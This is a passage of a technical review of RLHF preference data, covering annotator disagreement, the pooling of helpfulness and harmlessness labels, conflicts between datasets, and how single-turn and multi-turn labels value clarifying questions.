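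They made a prediction only when one reply was better on at least one quality and no worse on any other. For such a pair, the prediction doesn't depend on how an annotator weights the qualities. If reply A is more helpful than B and just as truthful and harmless, anyone who judges the replies this way and cares at all about helpfulness should choose A.

The annotators' own ratings almost always matched their overall choices, favouring the reply they had rejected in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When Pan and colleagues used the average ratings of the other annotators instead, the error rate on the same comparisons rose to 28.8%. Using the ratings of just one other annotator produced a similar increase, so averaging wasn't the cause.

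Different weights on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness could not explain the errors in these comparisons, so annotators disagreed about how helpful, truthful or harmless the responses were. Such disputes within a single quality help explain why asking separate questions raised agreement only modestly in Safe RLHF.

We can't learn much from this result about cases like the padlock, in which one reply is more helpful and the other more harmless, because Pan and colleagues' rule makes no prediction for them. They separately identified some MultiPref pairs on which all four annotators agreed that the qualities conflicted, but used them to test LLM judges rather than to study the annotators' weights.

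The 0.6% error rate may also be artificially low, because people may choose a favourite first and then adjust the other ratings to fit. "Helpful" is broad enough that someone who likes short replies could sincerely call the short one more helpful. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who take the word to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Each might apply their own meaning consistently for years and so appear reliable on a repeat test, which would not show that they were answering different questions.

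The ratings also don't show whether a label reflects a lasting view or a slip. An annotator who overlooks a paragraph could mistakenly mark the reply as less helpful and reject it overall, so the two answers would be consistent even though both were wrong.

### When several replies are acceptable

Some labels may conflict because the annotator had no real objection to either reply. When Chua and colleagues let three Malaysian participants accept as many replies as they liked, most prompts had at least two replies with majority support. A majority accepted the reply in position A for 79 of the 107 prompts and the reply in position C for 73. With only one winner per prompt, however, A won 57 prompts and C won 14.

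Ties probably exaggerate A's lead. With only three participants per prompt, replies often get the same number of votes. A won 21 more prompts than B, even though B had slightly more acceptances in total (220 against 212). This would happen if ties usually went to A.

An annotator who finds both replies acceptable but must pick a winner might choose A today and C next week without any change of opinion. MultiPref should have less of this problem because it lets annotators call a tie, and *ResponseRank* reports that about 26% of MultiPref's labels are ties. HelpSteer2-Preference doesn't allow ties.

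### The study that would settle it

To settle the question, a study would have a large panel label the same pairs twice, a few weeks apart. In the second round, the replies would appear in reverse order and annotators would not see their first choices. The study would include pairs that people agreed on as well as pairs that divided them, so researchers could check whether a suspected cause of disagreement, such as a difference in length, is more common in the divided pairs. Annotators would rate helpfulness, harmlessness and style separately, explain their choices, and be able to mark a tie. Researchers could also reword the prompt for some of the repeated pairs.

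Having annotators repeat some items wouldn't be very expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator, and estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. If 200 people each repeated 20 pairs, researchers would have 4,000 repeated judgments instead of 75.

Results should be reported separately for each cause of disagreement, because some disagreements may reflect lasting preferences and others noise. If people repeat 90% of their choices about length but two different people agree only 55% of the time, the formula implies that 44% of annotator pairs have opposite preferences. That would be a good reason to adapt length to the user. If people repeat 65% of their choices between replies with factual errors and two different people agree 63% of the time, only 7% of pairs have opposite preferences, and better fact-checking would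 help more than a personalised reward.

Only some 200 pairs in MultiPref, about 2%, involve a conflict between answering and refusing. The researchers would have to add many more to find out whether people who put harmlessness first still do so a month later.

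## What is lost when helpfulness and harmlessness labels are pooled?

Labels can conflict even when all annotators have the same priorities, because a developer may ask them different questions. Suppose some annotators judge which padlock reply is more helpful and others judge which is more harmless. The first group ranks the full answer first, the partial answer second and the refusal last, and the second group ranks them in reverse. If 60% of the labels are about helpfulness and the developer pools them all, each of the three pairs splits 60/40 in favor of the more helpful reply, and the full answer gets the highest reward.

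The original padlock population produces the same splits when its members always pick the reply they value more. A reward model can't distinguish labels collected under two different instructions from labels given by people who weigh helpfulness and harmlessness differently. Recording the instruction beside each label would resolve the first case by separating the labels into two sets, each without disagreement. It wouldn't resolve the second, because everyone answered the same question. Asking about each quality separately still wouldn't settle how to weigh them.

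### Two kinds of label with opposite instructions

Much of the evidence comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic built from two separate tasks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers talked to a model and compared two possible replies at each step. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with work such as answering questions or editing documents, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply, so the harmlessness labels are the reverse of their choices.

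The helpfulness conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on, while the harmlessness conversations got worse. Bai and colleagues wanted to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but thought this design was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. The harmlessness conversations may give a reward model many comparisons between two bad replies and few examples like the partial padlock answer.

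Anthropic didn't define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let the crowdworkers interpret the words for themselves, so each set of labels can still contain differences between people. For example, one worker might consider an insult worse than a lock-picking guide, while another thinks the opposite. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on roughly 63% of comparisons, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26 if both answers are equally common.

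Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one kind of label, helpfulness or harmlessness, did much worse than chance on the other, picking the wrong reply well over half the time. This is presumably because the more helpful reply to a harmful request is often the more harmful one.

Yet reward models trained on both kinds of label could give higher scores to helpful replies to ordinary requests and to polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger models did better on both kinds of request, and their results depended less on the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness labels. Chat models trained on both kinds of label were also very helpful, and they were much less harmful than those trained on helpfulness labels alone.

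Pooling removes the record of which criterion each label reflects, but a reward model can often infer the criterion from the prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues noticed this when they first trained on HH-RLHF. Most prompts in the helpfulness data were innocent, and most in the harmlessness data were attempts to elicit harm, so their pooled models scored responses to each kind of prompt by the appropriate standard. This resembles the switch that Meta deliberately built for Llama 2. Such inference should work least well on requests like the padlock one, which could come from a locked-out tenant or a thief.

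### When the prompt no longer reveals the criterion

To remove that clue, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset under the opposite criterion, so some innocent prompts had harmlessness labels and some harmful prompts had helpfulness labels. As a check, they also had GPT-3.5 apply the original criterion, and it matched the human label 63% of the time.

They then trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and tested them in two ways. The first test used 187 pairs of replies to adversarial prompts, with one safe and one harmful reply in each pair. The second measured how often, on ordinary prompts, a model picked the reply that annotators had found more helpful.

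| Labels and reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary pooled reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean-and-variance model | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same model, scored by its 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, categorical model | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, scored by its 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

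Pooling reduced safety much more than helpfulness. The ordinary pooled model's helpfulness accuracy was about 4 points below that of the model trained only on helpfulness. On adversarial prompts, it favoured the harmful reply 21 points more often than the model trained only on harmlessness.

Suppose the helpfulness labels favour reply A over reply B by 75 to 25. On an ordinary request, the harmlessness labels might split evenly. Pooling equal numbers of both gives 62.5 to 37.5, so A still gets the higher reward, but the reward gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.51. If A is harmful, the harmlessness labels might favour B by 90 to 10, but the pooled labels would favour B by only 57.5 to 42.5. If 62% of the labels were about helpfulness instead of half, the harmful reply would get the higher reward.

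The harmlessness-only model's helpfulness accuracy of 49.5%, which is close to chance, fits this explanation. The corresponding models that Bai and colleagues trained did much worse than chance. The relabelled data included harmlessness judgments on innocent prompts, where the safer reply isn't necessarily less helpful, so the model was less likely to learn to score unhelpful replies highly.

A developer who had recorded the criterion behind each label could use the harmlessness model on adversarial prompts and the helpfulness model on ordinary ones. That would bring the two figures back to 3.7% and 72.6% if the developer could tell the prompts apart. A weighted sum of the two scores would probably do less well on each test but wouldn't require sorting the prompts.

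The researchers created the conflict by changing the question, so this experiment measures the loss from mixing instructions and doesn't show what happens when people have different priorities. The relabelling also made pooling harder than it would be with Anthropic's original HH-RLHF labels, so the 25.1% figure isn't an estimate of how a reward model trained on those labels would behave.

### What remains after recording the criterion

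Pooling the labels also lowered r², the share of variation explained by differences between replies (introduced with the distributional models). For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the combined labels. Separating the labels therefore removed much of the hidden context, but 11% of the variation remained unexplained for helpfulness and 23% for harmlessness. The unexplained variation could include people's different ideas of harm, ordinary mistakes and errors by GPT-3.5.

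The categorical model also explained less variation on the combined labels, with r² falling from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. But the two models give different estimates of how much of the unexplained variation comes from mixing. With the mean-and-variance model, the unexplained share rises from an average of 17% on separate labels to 47% on combined ones, so mixing accounts for most of it. With the categorical model, it rises from 42% to 59%, so most of it was already there. The categorical model was trained with a small bonus for spreading out its predictions, which may have inflated its unexplained shares. The results support the claim that mixing adds hidden context, but they can't establish whether mixing matters more than differences between people.

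Scoring replies by a low quantile recovered some of the lost safety without using the criterion. The categorical model favoured the harmful reply in 13.4% of pairs with this scoring and 32.1% with normal scoring. Part of that improvement comes from the categorical model's poor starting point, since the ordinary pooled model favoured the harmful reply in 25.1% of pairs. Compared with the ordinary model, low-quantile scoring closed a little over half of the gap to the harmlessness-only model and lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 points. The mean-and-variance version improved less, favouring nine fewer harmful replies out of 187 than the ordinary model, which could be chance.

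### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova looked more closely at what happens inside a reward model that learns from both kinds of label. They trained six small language models, three from GPT-2 and three from SmolLM2, separately on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half and the whole dataset. They used three random seeds for each combination, which gave 54 reward models. Unlike the 7-billion-parameter experiment, this one used Anthropic's original labels.

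The table shows accuracy averaged over the six starting models. XSTest is a set of prompts for checking whether safety training makes models refuse too much.

| Test | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| XSTest: refuse harmful requests | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest: answer innocent requests that sound alarming | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
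| Average of 17 helpfulness tests | 51% | 44% | 50% |
| Average of 8 harmlessness tests | 31% | 71% | 61% |

On most tests, the mixed models did worse than the better specialised model. On dangerous requests, for example, accuracy fell from 96% to 42%. But the specialised models often succeeded by favouring the same kind of reply regardless of the request. The harmlessness models almost always preferred a refusal, which is right for harmful requests and wrong for innocent ones. Only the mixed models had learned much about when to refuse, averaging 75% across the two XSTest rows, while both specialised models averaged just over 50%.

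Tanwar and Atanasova summarise the loss with a measure they call *behavioural retention*. They take the comparisons that at least one of the two specialised models got right and calculate the share that the mixed model also got right. Retention averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tests and 0.62 on the harmlessness tests.

These figures make the loss look larger than it is. If one model always preferred refusals and another always preferred compliance, every XSTest comparison would be judged correctly by one of them. A mixed model with 75% accuracy would then have a retention of only 0.75, even though each specialised model was right only half the time. On the helpfulness tests, the mixed models were on average only about one point less accurate than the helpfulness models, so much of the missing retention must come from comparisons that the harmlessness models got right. In one test that penalises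 replies to a similar but different instruction, the harmlessness models scored 74%, the helpfulness models 23% and the mixed models 21%.

The accuracy lost by mixing labels can also depend on model size. On held-out HH-RLHF labels, the mixed SmolLM2 models were less accurate than the average of their specialised counterparts by about six points at 135 million parameters, four at 360 million and one at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend, with gaps of about five, four and six points from smallest to largest. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, whose models had up to 52 billion parameters, also found that larger reward models were more robust to mixed data. Mixing may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly for large reward models when the criterion is clear from the prompt, as it usually is in HH-RLHF.

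### Shared neurons that push in opposite directions

The researchers next looked for the conflict inside the models. For each specialised model, they selected the 10% of neurons (units in the network) that were most active on its own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%.

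In the mixed models, switching off the neurons shared by the helpfulness and harmlessness sets lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on the harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on the helpfulness tests. Switching off neurons that belonged to only one of the sets lowered accuracy by little more than one point at most.

Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons had the same function for both criteria by copying their activity from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored the result +1 when both copies changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 when they changed it in opposite directions and 0 when neither had an effect. The average on the harmlessness tests was −0.500, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. If every copy had some effect, −0.500 would mean that the changes were opposite three times out of four.

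On the helpfulness tests, however, the average was −0.039, barely different from zero. The evidence for a direct conflict therefore comes mainly from decisions about refusing and complying, where the two specialised models prefer opposite replies anyway. The test helps locate where the mixed models represent that conflict, but it does not measure how much a larger model would lose because of it.

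These results concern labels collected under different instructions. Anthropic knew whether each crowdworker had been asked about helpfulness or harmlessness, so a developer could train separate reward models, as in Safe RLHF, or give one model the criterion as an extra input. The retention scores and neuron tests don't show whether two crowdworkers with the same instruction would weigh harm differently.

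### Conflicts between datasets

Developers also combine whole datasets, each with its own annotators, prompts and instructions. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method, WIMHF, for finding out what each dataset rewards. It works in four steps:

1. Convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's.
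2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each difference from a few active features. The researchers used 32 features per dataset, with about four active for a typical pair.
3. Ask a language model to describe each feature from examples, then test the description on 300 other pairs and discard it if it doesn't fit.
4. Estimate how each feature affects the label after accounting for length.

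The last step fits the model

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length),

where the feature measures how much more strongly reply A shows some quality than reply B. The researchers don't have to guess in advance which qualities matter. On LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, the features captured 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. On HH-RLHF they captured only 30%, so the descriptions of that dataset leave out much more.

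| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual role play or descriptions | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

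A reward model trained on both HH-RLHF and LMArena would therefore receive opposite training signals about refusals. The signals about tone would also conflict, since jokes and informal language tended to help a reply on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it on HH-RLHF and PRISM.

The datasets can't show whether LMArena's voters care less about harm than Anthropic's crowdworkers. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to identify the more harmful reply, while LMArena's voters picked the reply they preferred. One person could follow both instructions honestly and prefer the reply they had marked as more harmful. The prompts and the people differed too. Recording each label's dataset would let a reward model learn the two patterns separately, but the developer would still have to decide which pattern to apply to a new request.

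LMArena's votes weren't unanimous either. Because reply order was randomised, a 31-point difference implies the refusing reply won roughly 35% of the time and the other reply 65%. The 35% could come from people who care more about safety, or from requests that nearly everyone thought the model should refuse. With only one vote on a typical pair, the data can't distinguish these explanations.

### Replacing the voters' choice

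Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to find the LMArena pairs in which one reply most clearly refused and the other often contained unsafe material. They reversed up to 1,000 of those labels and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified dataset. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Scores on the other parts of the benchmark changed by no more than the margin of error.

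This is a large improvement from a small change to the data, although the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The voters apparently preferred the replies they chose, so relabelling replaced their preferences with the researchers' explicit safety standard rather than recovering a criterion that somebody forgot to record. Whether that is justified depends on the standard. As with limits on personalisation, overriding people's choices is easier to defend for seriously harmful material than for jokes or bulleted lists.

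The choice also changes which models appear to be best. When the researchers reversed votes of the same kind and recalculated the leaderboard, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Different weights under the same instructions

To measure differences between people, researchers need several labels from each person, all given under the same instructions. Movva and colleagues got such labels from Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators started conversations about values and compared four replies from the same model. The researchers replaced the shared weight β with a separate weight for each annotator and assumed that these weights were normally distributed.

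Annotators differed most on formatting. The weight on paragraphs instead of bulleted lists averaged −0.37, so most annotators preferred lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. The standard deviation of this weight was 0.42, compared with about 0.22 for the next most divisive features. This is the style weight v from the padlock formula, estimated for real people, and it is positive for some and negative for others.

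Here the developer needs to know who gave each label, so recording the criterion would not help. The researchers used up to 16 conversations from each frequent annotator to adjust only that person's weight on paragraphs, leaving political and other value-laden features alone. This improved predictions on new conversations by up to 1.1%, a small gain, but from changing a single low-risk weight.

The same analysis would be more revealing for harmlessness, but Community Alignment is poorly suited to it. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can measure a preference only if the replies within a pair differ in that respect, and Community Alignment's replies differ mainly in topic and values. PRISM's replies vary more in whether models engage or refuse, and it records who gave each rating, but most participants had only a few conversations. A suitable dataset would need many borderline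 requests per person, each with a full answer, a safer partial answer and a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues examined an LLM judge's choices on pairs where people's preferences diverged and one reply complied while the other refused. The judge favoured the complying reply in 68% of cases and the refusing one in 18%. If the remaining 14% were ties worth half a win each, a model that always complied would earn 75% of the available credit on these pairs.

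The annotators worked under the same instructions, so recording the criterion wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Some of it may have been error, but where people weighed harm differently, the judge's verdict favors one group's priorities over the other's. A benchmark could report results on these pairs separately, so that a more cautious model doesn't simply look worse.

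## Can a label on one reply judge a clarifying question?

A clarifying question is harder to judge than length or format, which annotators can assess from the reply alone. Its value depends on whether the user answers it and whether the model makes use of the answer, but annotators usually choose between the two replies before either has happened. This affects many labels, since underspecified requests contributed to about a fifth of the pairs that divided annotators in the study of diverging preferences by Zhang and colleagues.

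For a *single-turn label*, annotators compare only the two replies, while for a *double-turn label* they compare what the user has received after answering any clarifying question. The two labels can favour opposite replies even when annotators make no mistakes.

Suppose that 60% of users who ask "What's the best way to get to Cambridge?" mean the city in England and 40% mean the one in Massachusetts. Directions to the English city are worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second, an average of 0.6. A clarifying question gets everyone the right directions after a delay, so it is worth 1 − c, where c is the value lost to the extra turn. The question is better on average whenever c is below 0.4, and the earlier value of 0.7 for the question meets that condition because it makes c 0.3.

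If each annotator judges by their own reading of the request, those who think of England see a correct answer next to a needless delay, so they prefer the answer however small c is. The others prefer the question, so the labels favour the direct answer by 60 to 40 whether c is 0.01 or 0.39, and a reward model fitted to them ranks the two replies in the wrong order.

Annotators can avoid this by considering how other people might read the prompt, but they then have to imagine a meaning they didn't first think of and a conversation that hasn't taken place.

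Some annotators may also give a clarifying question no credit because it contains no answer. The Massachusetts group would then find the two replies equally useless. If its labels split evenly, the direct answer wins 80 to 20, and its lead in reward over the question rises from 0.41 to 1.39.

Hesitation helped the pooled reward in the padlock example, but it helps here only if annotators anticipate the next turn. With β = 5 and c = 0.1, annotators who give the question its full value of 0.9 prefer it by 62 to 38. If they give it no credit, they still prefer the direct answer by about 80 to 20.

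### Why single-turn training may discourage questions

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways ordinary RLHF can undervalue clarifying questions. Annotators may guess wrongly what users want, and the training objective counts only the value of the next reply, whereas users care about the whole conversation. An annotator may therefore consider a wrong or long-winded attempt at an answer more helpful than a question.

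They estimate that more than 23% of 600 English requests from a public chat dataset left out something essential. The figure is approximate because a language model sorted the requests. GPT-4 usually answered the incomplete requests directly or listed answers for several possibilities, and seldom asked a short question.

Herlihy and colleagues ran a test with simulated users who wanted film recommendations. A clarifying question scored zero in the first turn because it recommended no films. After the second turn, conversations that began with a question scored much higher than the others when the original request was very vague. The researchers didn't train a model on different labels, so their test shows that GPT-4 asked too few clarifying questions in this setting, but not that single-turn labels were the cause.

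In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied the things people say to check that they understand each other, such as clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. In UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset, 13.77% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. When models were trained on human preference data, their rate of these checks fell by an average of 12.1% after direct preference optimisation and 7.0% after PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

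When Shaikh and colleagues trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of its messages in simulated emotional support conversations. Clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, but they were too rare to show a trend, so the result is better evidence about questions in general than about clarifying questions. Human supporters in the same conversations asked clarifying questions in 3.1% of their messages.

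Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more follow-up questions increased them from 10.8% to 42.3% of its messages, well above the human rate of 27.9%. Its agreement with the human supporters about when to ask them improved but remained poor, with kappa rising from 0.12 to 0.26. A training signal has to distinguish useful questions from needless ones.

### Labels that include the next turn

One way to judge a clarifying question is by what happens after the user answers it. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) had one language model question another that played a user with hidden preferences. They trained the questioning model on the conversations that made a tailored answer most probable. After two rounds, its answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. The researchers also had to train it on ordinary answers, because a model rewarded only for good questions could keep asking them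 instead of responding.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, turned the idea into a way of making preference labels. They used short factual questions with one or more known answers, and simulated one user for each answer:

1. The model writes several possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question according to the answer that user expects.
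3. The model uses the reply to give a final answer.
4. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they expect. The direct answer gets a score in the same way, without the extra turn.
5. The higher score wins, and a tie goes to the direct answer.

Suppose the Cambridge request has one simulated user for each city. The direct answer satisfies one of them and scores 0.5. A clarifying question that gets both users the right directions scores 1 and is preferred. If the model misuses one user's reply, the question also scores 0.5, and the tie rule favours the direct answer.

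How replies are scored matters as much as the extra turn. If real annotators saw the whole conversation and then voted for the reply they preferred, those who meant England would still choose the direct answer because it got them the same directions sooner, so the vote would remain 60 to 40. Zhang, Knox and Choi avoid this by counting how many users each reply satisfies.

They tested the labels on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of expected answers a model found with the share of its answers that were right. For the single-turn labels, they had an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million preferences, choose between clarifying questions.

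| Base model | Always answers directly | Always asks, single-turn labels | Always asks, double-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The double-turn labels improved F1 by about 4 to 6 points over the single-turn ones (the paper summarises the gain as 4–5%). But the improvement was larger on unambiguous questions (about 7 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5 points). If the models had mainly learned to find out what users meant, we would expect a larger improvement on the ambiguous questions.

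Zhang, Knox and Choi suggest that clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer even when a request is clear. However, the simulated users may have made this too easy, because they already knew the answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still give a useful hint. Someone who really wants to know a fact usually can't give such a hint.

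The researchers also trained models to choose between asking and answering, and report a 3% improvement over existing methods in judging when to ask. The Llama 2 version made the right decision about answering directly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for choosing at random while answering directly equally often. It was barely better than chance at asking when people considered a request ambiguous (53.7% against 52.1%), while a separate classifier trained for this decision scored 59.0%. The model had learned from the double-turn labels to ask when an extra reply would help it answer correctly, which isn't quite the same as recognizing when people find a request ambiguous.

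Several choices in this method would matter for a real chat model. Each possible answer counts equally, so a meaning that 1% of users have in mind gets as much weight as one shared by 99%. The penalty for asking only breaks ties, so a question beats a direct answer if it satisfies even one more simulated user, however annoying the others find it. The conversation also ends after a direct answer, so a user who gets the wrong one cannot correct it.

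A double-turn label also depends on how well the model gives the final answer. When Zhang, Knox and Choi used one model for both the question and the answer, instead of a separate model for each, F1 fell by 2 to 4 points. A question that deserves a low score with a weak model might deserve a high one after the model improves, so developers would have to refresh these labels during training.

### Longer conversations and a study with real users

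Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead and let the conversation continue after any kind of reply. For each possible reply, they simulate the next few turns and calculate

reward = average over simulated conversations of (task success − cost of length + interactivity).

Task success might be the share of code that passes its tests. The penalty increases with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a limit. An LLM judge scores interactivity. A direct answer can still score well if the user accepts it or corrects it quickly.

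In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also converts everything to lowercase and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asks about the user's requirements first. An LLM judge scoring immediate helpfulness scores the code higher, but the reward based on future turns is higher for the questions because they lead to a correct function.

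Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward on document writing, coding and mathematics. On average, the trained model did 18.5% better than the best of the versions without this training, one of which was instructed to ask questions. On document writing, rewards that took later turns into account also worked better than rewards for the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward included length and interactivity, so the gain didn't come only from rewarding a more talkative style.

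In a user study, 201 paid participants each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People finished 15.6% faster with CollabLLM than with the model instructed to ask questions.

These results count against the claim that asking always wastes time. Participants' comments suggest that the quality of the questions matters. One person liked being made to think of new things, while others complained that an assistant repeated questions or asked for information they had already given.

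Even so, the study's design favoured clarifying questions. Participants began with only a rough idea of a document and had to take at least eight turns, so they couldn't leave when an assistant answered a quick request with a question, as an ordinary user can. CollabLLM also guided people through the writing in other ways, so clarifying questions may explain only part of the improvement.

### What needless questions cost

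Training a model to ask more useful questions can also make it ask more unnecessary ones. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on questions about a text, some of them ambiguous. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original Llama model. But it also asked on 28% of the unambiguous ones, compared with 10% for Llama.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how common ambiguous requests are. Suppose they make up 23% of requests, which is Herlihy and colleagues' estimate for essential omissions, and that a guess is right 60% of the time. For every 100 requests, the trained model would ask about 8 more useful questions and 14 more needless ones. Each useful question gains 0.4 − c, and each needless one loses c. The extra questions improve the average only if c is below 0.15, much less than the limit of 0.4 for a request known to be ambiguous.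 The figures come from different kinds of request, so this is only a rough illustration.

A benchmark from July 2026 makes the cost part of the score. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, give a simulated user one hidden meaning from a list and let the model ask up to five questions. The model's reward for the conversation is

reward = success − cost − penalties,

where success is 1 if the model identifies the right meaning and 0 otherwise. The cost depends on how much the model writes, and the penalties cover problems such as irrelevant questions or asking again after the meaning is clear. *Regret* is the difference between this reward and what a reference strategy earns on the same request.

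| Model | Identified the right meaning | Average turns spent asking | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 |

Llama 4 Scout identified the right meaning as often as GPT-4.1 but scored lower because it kept asking questions for longer. K2-V2 almost never asked and usually guessed wrong. K2-Think V2 scored lowest, partly because it asked too many questions and partly because its long output made each turn cost about 11 times as much as Llama 4 Scout's.

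Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how clearly the user can answer it. When the simulated users gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash used almost twice as many turns to ask questions, yet its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Llama 4 Maverick also asked more, but its success rate stayed at 77%.

Ta and colleagues don't count the user's effort against a question, so a short question that requires a long reply gets only a small penalty. They also make every meaning equally likely and leave out requests with one overwhelmingly likely meaning. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model resolves a real ambiguity, but is a weaker test of whether it makes an obvious guess when it should. They acknowledge that the right balance between success and penalty varies, since an extra check may be worth more when the stakes are high.

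### How LLM judges score questions

An LLM judge that scores one reply at a time has the same problem as a single-turn annotator. In their work on diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues had a judge score replies to underspecified prompts. Replies that covered several possible meanings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while clarifying questions averaged 6.94.

They found a similar pattern in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Six of the divisive prompts they checked by hand were ambiguous requests that at least one model answered with a clarifying question, and that reply lost in five of them. The sample is very small. If clarifying questions had an even chance of winning, they would still lose at least five of six comparisons about 11% of the time.

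The judge's scores may be right, because a reply that covers several meanings could be more useful than a question. But a developer who trains against such a judge, or uses it to choose between models, will favour one way of handling ambiguity without having tested which works better for users. A fairer test would continue the conversation after each reply and compare the outcomes.

### When a guess or a list is better

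The original Cambridge example undervalues direct answers because it assumes that someone who gets the wrong directions can't correct the misunderstanding. In a chat, the user can usually say "I meant Massachusetts". A model can make this easier by stating its assumption, as OpenAI's published policy suggests when one interpretation is much more likely than the others. It can also answer for both cities.

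Suppose correcting the model costs a user 0.3, the same as answering its question, and reading two short answers instead of one costs 0.1. The averages then change considerably:

| Reply | Value if the user means England | Value if the user means Massachusetts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for England, with no chance to correct | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Clarifying question | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
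| Directions for England, with a stated assumption | 1 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| Short directions for both cities | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

If e is the value lost when a user has to correct a wrong guess, the reply that states its assumption is worth 1 − 0.4e on average, because 40% of users have to correct it. Asking is better only when c is below 0.4e. A model should therefore guess when users can easily spot and fix a mistake, and ask when a mistake would waste a lot of work or go unnoticed. If the user asked the model to book a train rather than describe the route, e would be much higher.

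Listing answers works best when there are few of them. If each additional answer lowers the list's value to the reader by 0.1, a list of three is worth 0.8, which is more than the question's 0.7, but a list of five is worth only 0.6. A question can cover many possible meanings in one line, so it is more useful for a request such as "recommend a film".

The research covers these alternatives unevenly. Zhang, Knox and Choi acknowledge that a list may be better when there are only a few interpretations, but they didn't train their models to write one. In their film test, Herlihy and colleagues averaged the value of all the recommended films, so a list with one perfect film for each type of user would score poorly, even though every user could find a good film in it. They also measured the effort of reading a reply by its length, and clarifying questions were the shortest type of reply.

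### The taste that remains

Double-turn labels can show whether a question led to a better answer and whether the model used the information it received. If the conversation also continues after direct answers, the labels can show how often a guess was wrong. Annotators who see these facts about the conversation should have less to disagree about.

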